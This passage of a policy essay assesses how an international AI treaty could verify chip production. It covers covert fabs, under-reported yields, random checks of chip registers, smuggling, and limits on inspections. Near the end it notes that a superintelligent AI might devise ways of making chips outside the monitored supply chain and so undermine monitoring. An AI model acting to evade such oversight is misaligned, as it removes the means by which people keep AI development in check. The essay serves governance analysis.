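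The small-fab estimate partly supports proposals to monitor chip production, because buying 200 specialised machines abroad unnoticed seems nearly impossible. But the case for them is weaker in China, which has a large chip industry and makes a growing share of its own machines. Investigators there would have to find one undeclared fab among many ordinary ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs will probably remain unable to make frontier AI chips for some years. They expect such fabs to become feasible later, as dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, but the small-fab estimate gives little support for that expectation.

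They also expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden fabs do, because at any given limit on computing power the fab would be larger and easier to find. Their conclusion holds, but mainly because a data centre can be split among several sites and a fab cannot. A data centre in a single building is smaller than the fab only up to a point. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, one with more than 20,000 H100s draws more power than the small fab that could have made them. But the owner of 100,000 chips can split them among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and techniques for training one model across several sites are improving.

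The time it takes to build a secret fab is also a reason to hide existing chips instead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a violation that required 100,000 H100s when work on the fab began would require about 400 five years later, when the fab might finally be getting good yields. A government could more easily have hidden 400 chips at the start.

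The draft agreement would change this calculation by restricting research into better algorithms. If the restrictions worked, a violation would continue to require large numbers of chips, and any hidden chips would wear out or become obsolete. A secret fab would be one of the few sources of replacements, so it would be more dangerous ten or twenty years into a successful treaty than in the treaty's first few years. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, and this would probably cover China's EUV project.

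### Cheaper ways to cheat

Baker lists the main ways a country could obtain AI chips that a treaty's inspectors did not know about, and suggests checks for each. The middle column shows roughly what each method would involve for a government that wanted 100,000 H100-class processors.

| Method | What it would take | Baker's main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Under-report a known fab's output | About 1% of the yearly capacity of an Arizona-sized fab | Meters on machines, purchase records, gate checks |
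| Put undeclared machines in a known fab | Some extra machines, in a plant that already has staff and suppliers | Searches for machines and hidden rooms, purchase records, gate checks |
| Build an undeclared fab | About 200 machines, at least $5 billion and probably five to ten years | Satellites and spies, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Take chips from data centres, warehouses or lorries | 0.5% of the world's AI chips | Random checks of individual chips, cameras |
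| Pretend to destroy old chips | A large supply of retired chips | Inspectors present at the destruction, or a long storage period first |

A secret fab is by far the slowest and most expensive of these options. Undeclared machines in a known fab are a more realistic danger, as the wafer bridge between SMIC's two buildings suggests. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding them, since most are too large to move out of sight during a visit.

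Under-reported output could be much harder to catch. An Arizona-sized fab that made only H100-class processors would produce almost 19 million dies a year, including defective ones. To hide 100,000 good ones, the owner would need to understate the yield by only half a percentage point, for example by reporting 43.5% instead of 44%. Baker's meters and purchase records would reveal extra wafers but not a false yield. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty at plants that process plutonium in bulk, where measurement errors can be larger than the amount needed for a bomb. Dies are easier to account for because people can count them. The draft agreement treats defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Extending this rule to every die that failed its test would largely solve the problem.

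Once chips are on a register, random checks can reveal large thefts surprisingly cheaply. If M chips out of N are missing, the chance of picking a missing one is M/N. Baker gives a formula for the number of checks needed to find at least one with probability p, which for a single round of inspections is

checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M ÷ N).

If 100,000 of 20.2 million chips are missing, inspectors need 464 checks for a 90% chance of finding a gap. If 10,000 are missing, they need about 4,650 checks for the same chance. Owners could claim that missing chips had just been shipped, so Baker suggests requiring each site to keep chips for a minimum period. These checks can't detect chips that were never registered, so tracking has to begin at the fab.

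Many chips are already missing from public records. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The small fab would need one to ten years to make that many. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion, and the buyer could use them as soon as they arrived.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar figure by a different method. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. Some of the remaining chips probably belong to small companies that have nothing to hide. But a government that wanted a secret supply could start with these untraced chips, and the treaty's inspectors would have to find them before worrying much about a secret fab.

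### Doubts about verification

Sceptics can point to past failures of arms control monitoring. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while it was under IAEA inspection. Russia had been developing a missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty for about five years before the United States accused it of a violation. A similar delay might allow a secret fab to start making chips.

Baker replies that governments learned from such failures. After Iraq, they gave inspectors more power to visit undeclared sites, and by 2023 the strongest monitoring systems for nuclear weapons had no known major failures. Russia's cheating also gained it little before it was exposed. Five years after the American accusation, it reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles. This record is encouraging but limited, because few countries have seriously tried to cheat the strongest systems. Even a good system can stop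 working when a government withdraws its cooperation, as Iran has since done by keeping inspectors out of its damaged plants.

Baker tentatively considers the proposed system for AI chips highly reliable because a cheater would have to get past at least five layers of checks. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching the cheater and all five worked independently, the cheater would escape detection about 3% of the time. But a government might be able to weaken several layers at once by controlling the fab, the customs records and engineers' travel.

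Chipmakers would also object to inspectors seeing their processes and yields. Nearly all countries have accepted nuclear inspections despite similar worries, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The number of plants is manageable, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs needed for AI chips, while the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. However, frequent visits to a clean room could interrupt production, and Baker's low estimate of the cost assumes that inspectors can measure a fab's output without stopping it.

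More speculatively, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a superintelligent AI might invent ways of making advanced chips that avoid the existing supply chain, which could undermine the monitoring system. They think trying to design checks against this now is probably futile. This is an argument for reaching an agreement before such AI exists.

The draft agreement also makes it hard to inspect a suspected fab. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, which is too little time to empty a fab. But the council has to agree unanimously, and the draft does not exclude the suspected country from the vote, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues would also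 limit inspections of suspicious sites to 20 a year in each country. If satellites and power records produced a list of 1,000 possible fabs and data centres in one country, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all, so they would depend on informants to tell them where to look first.
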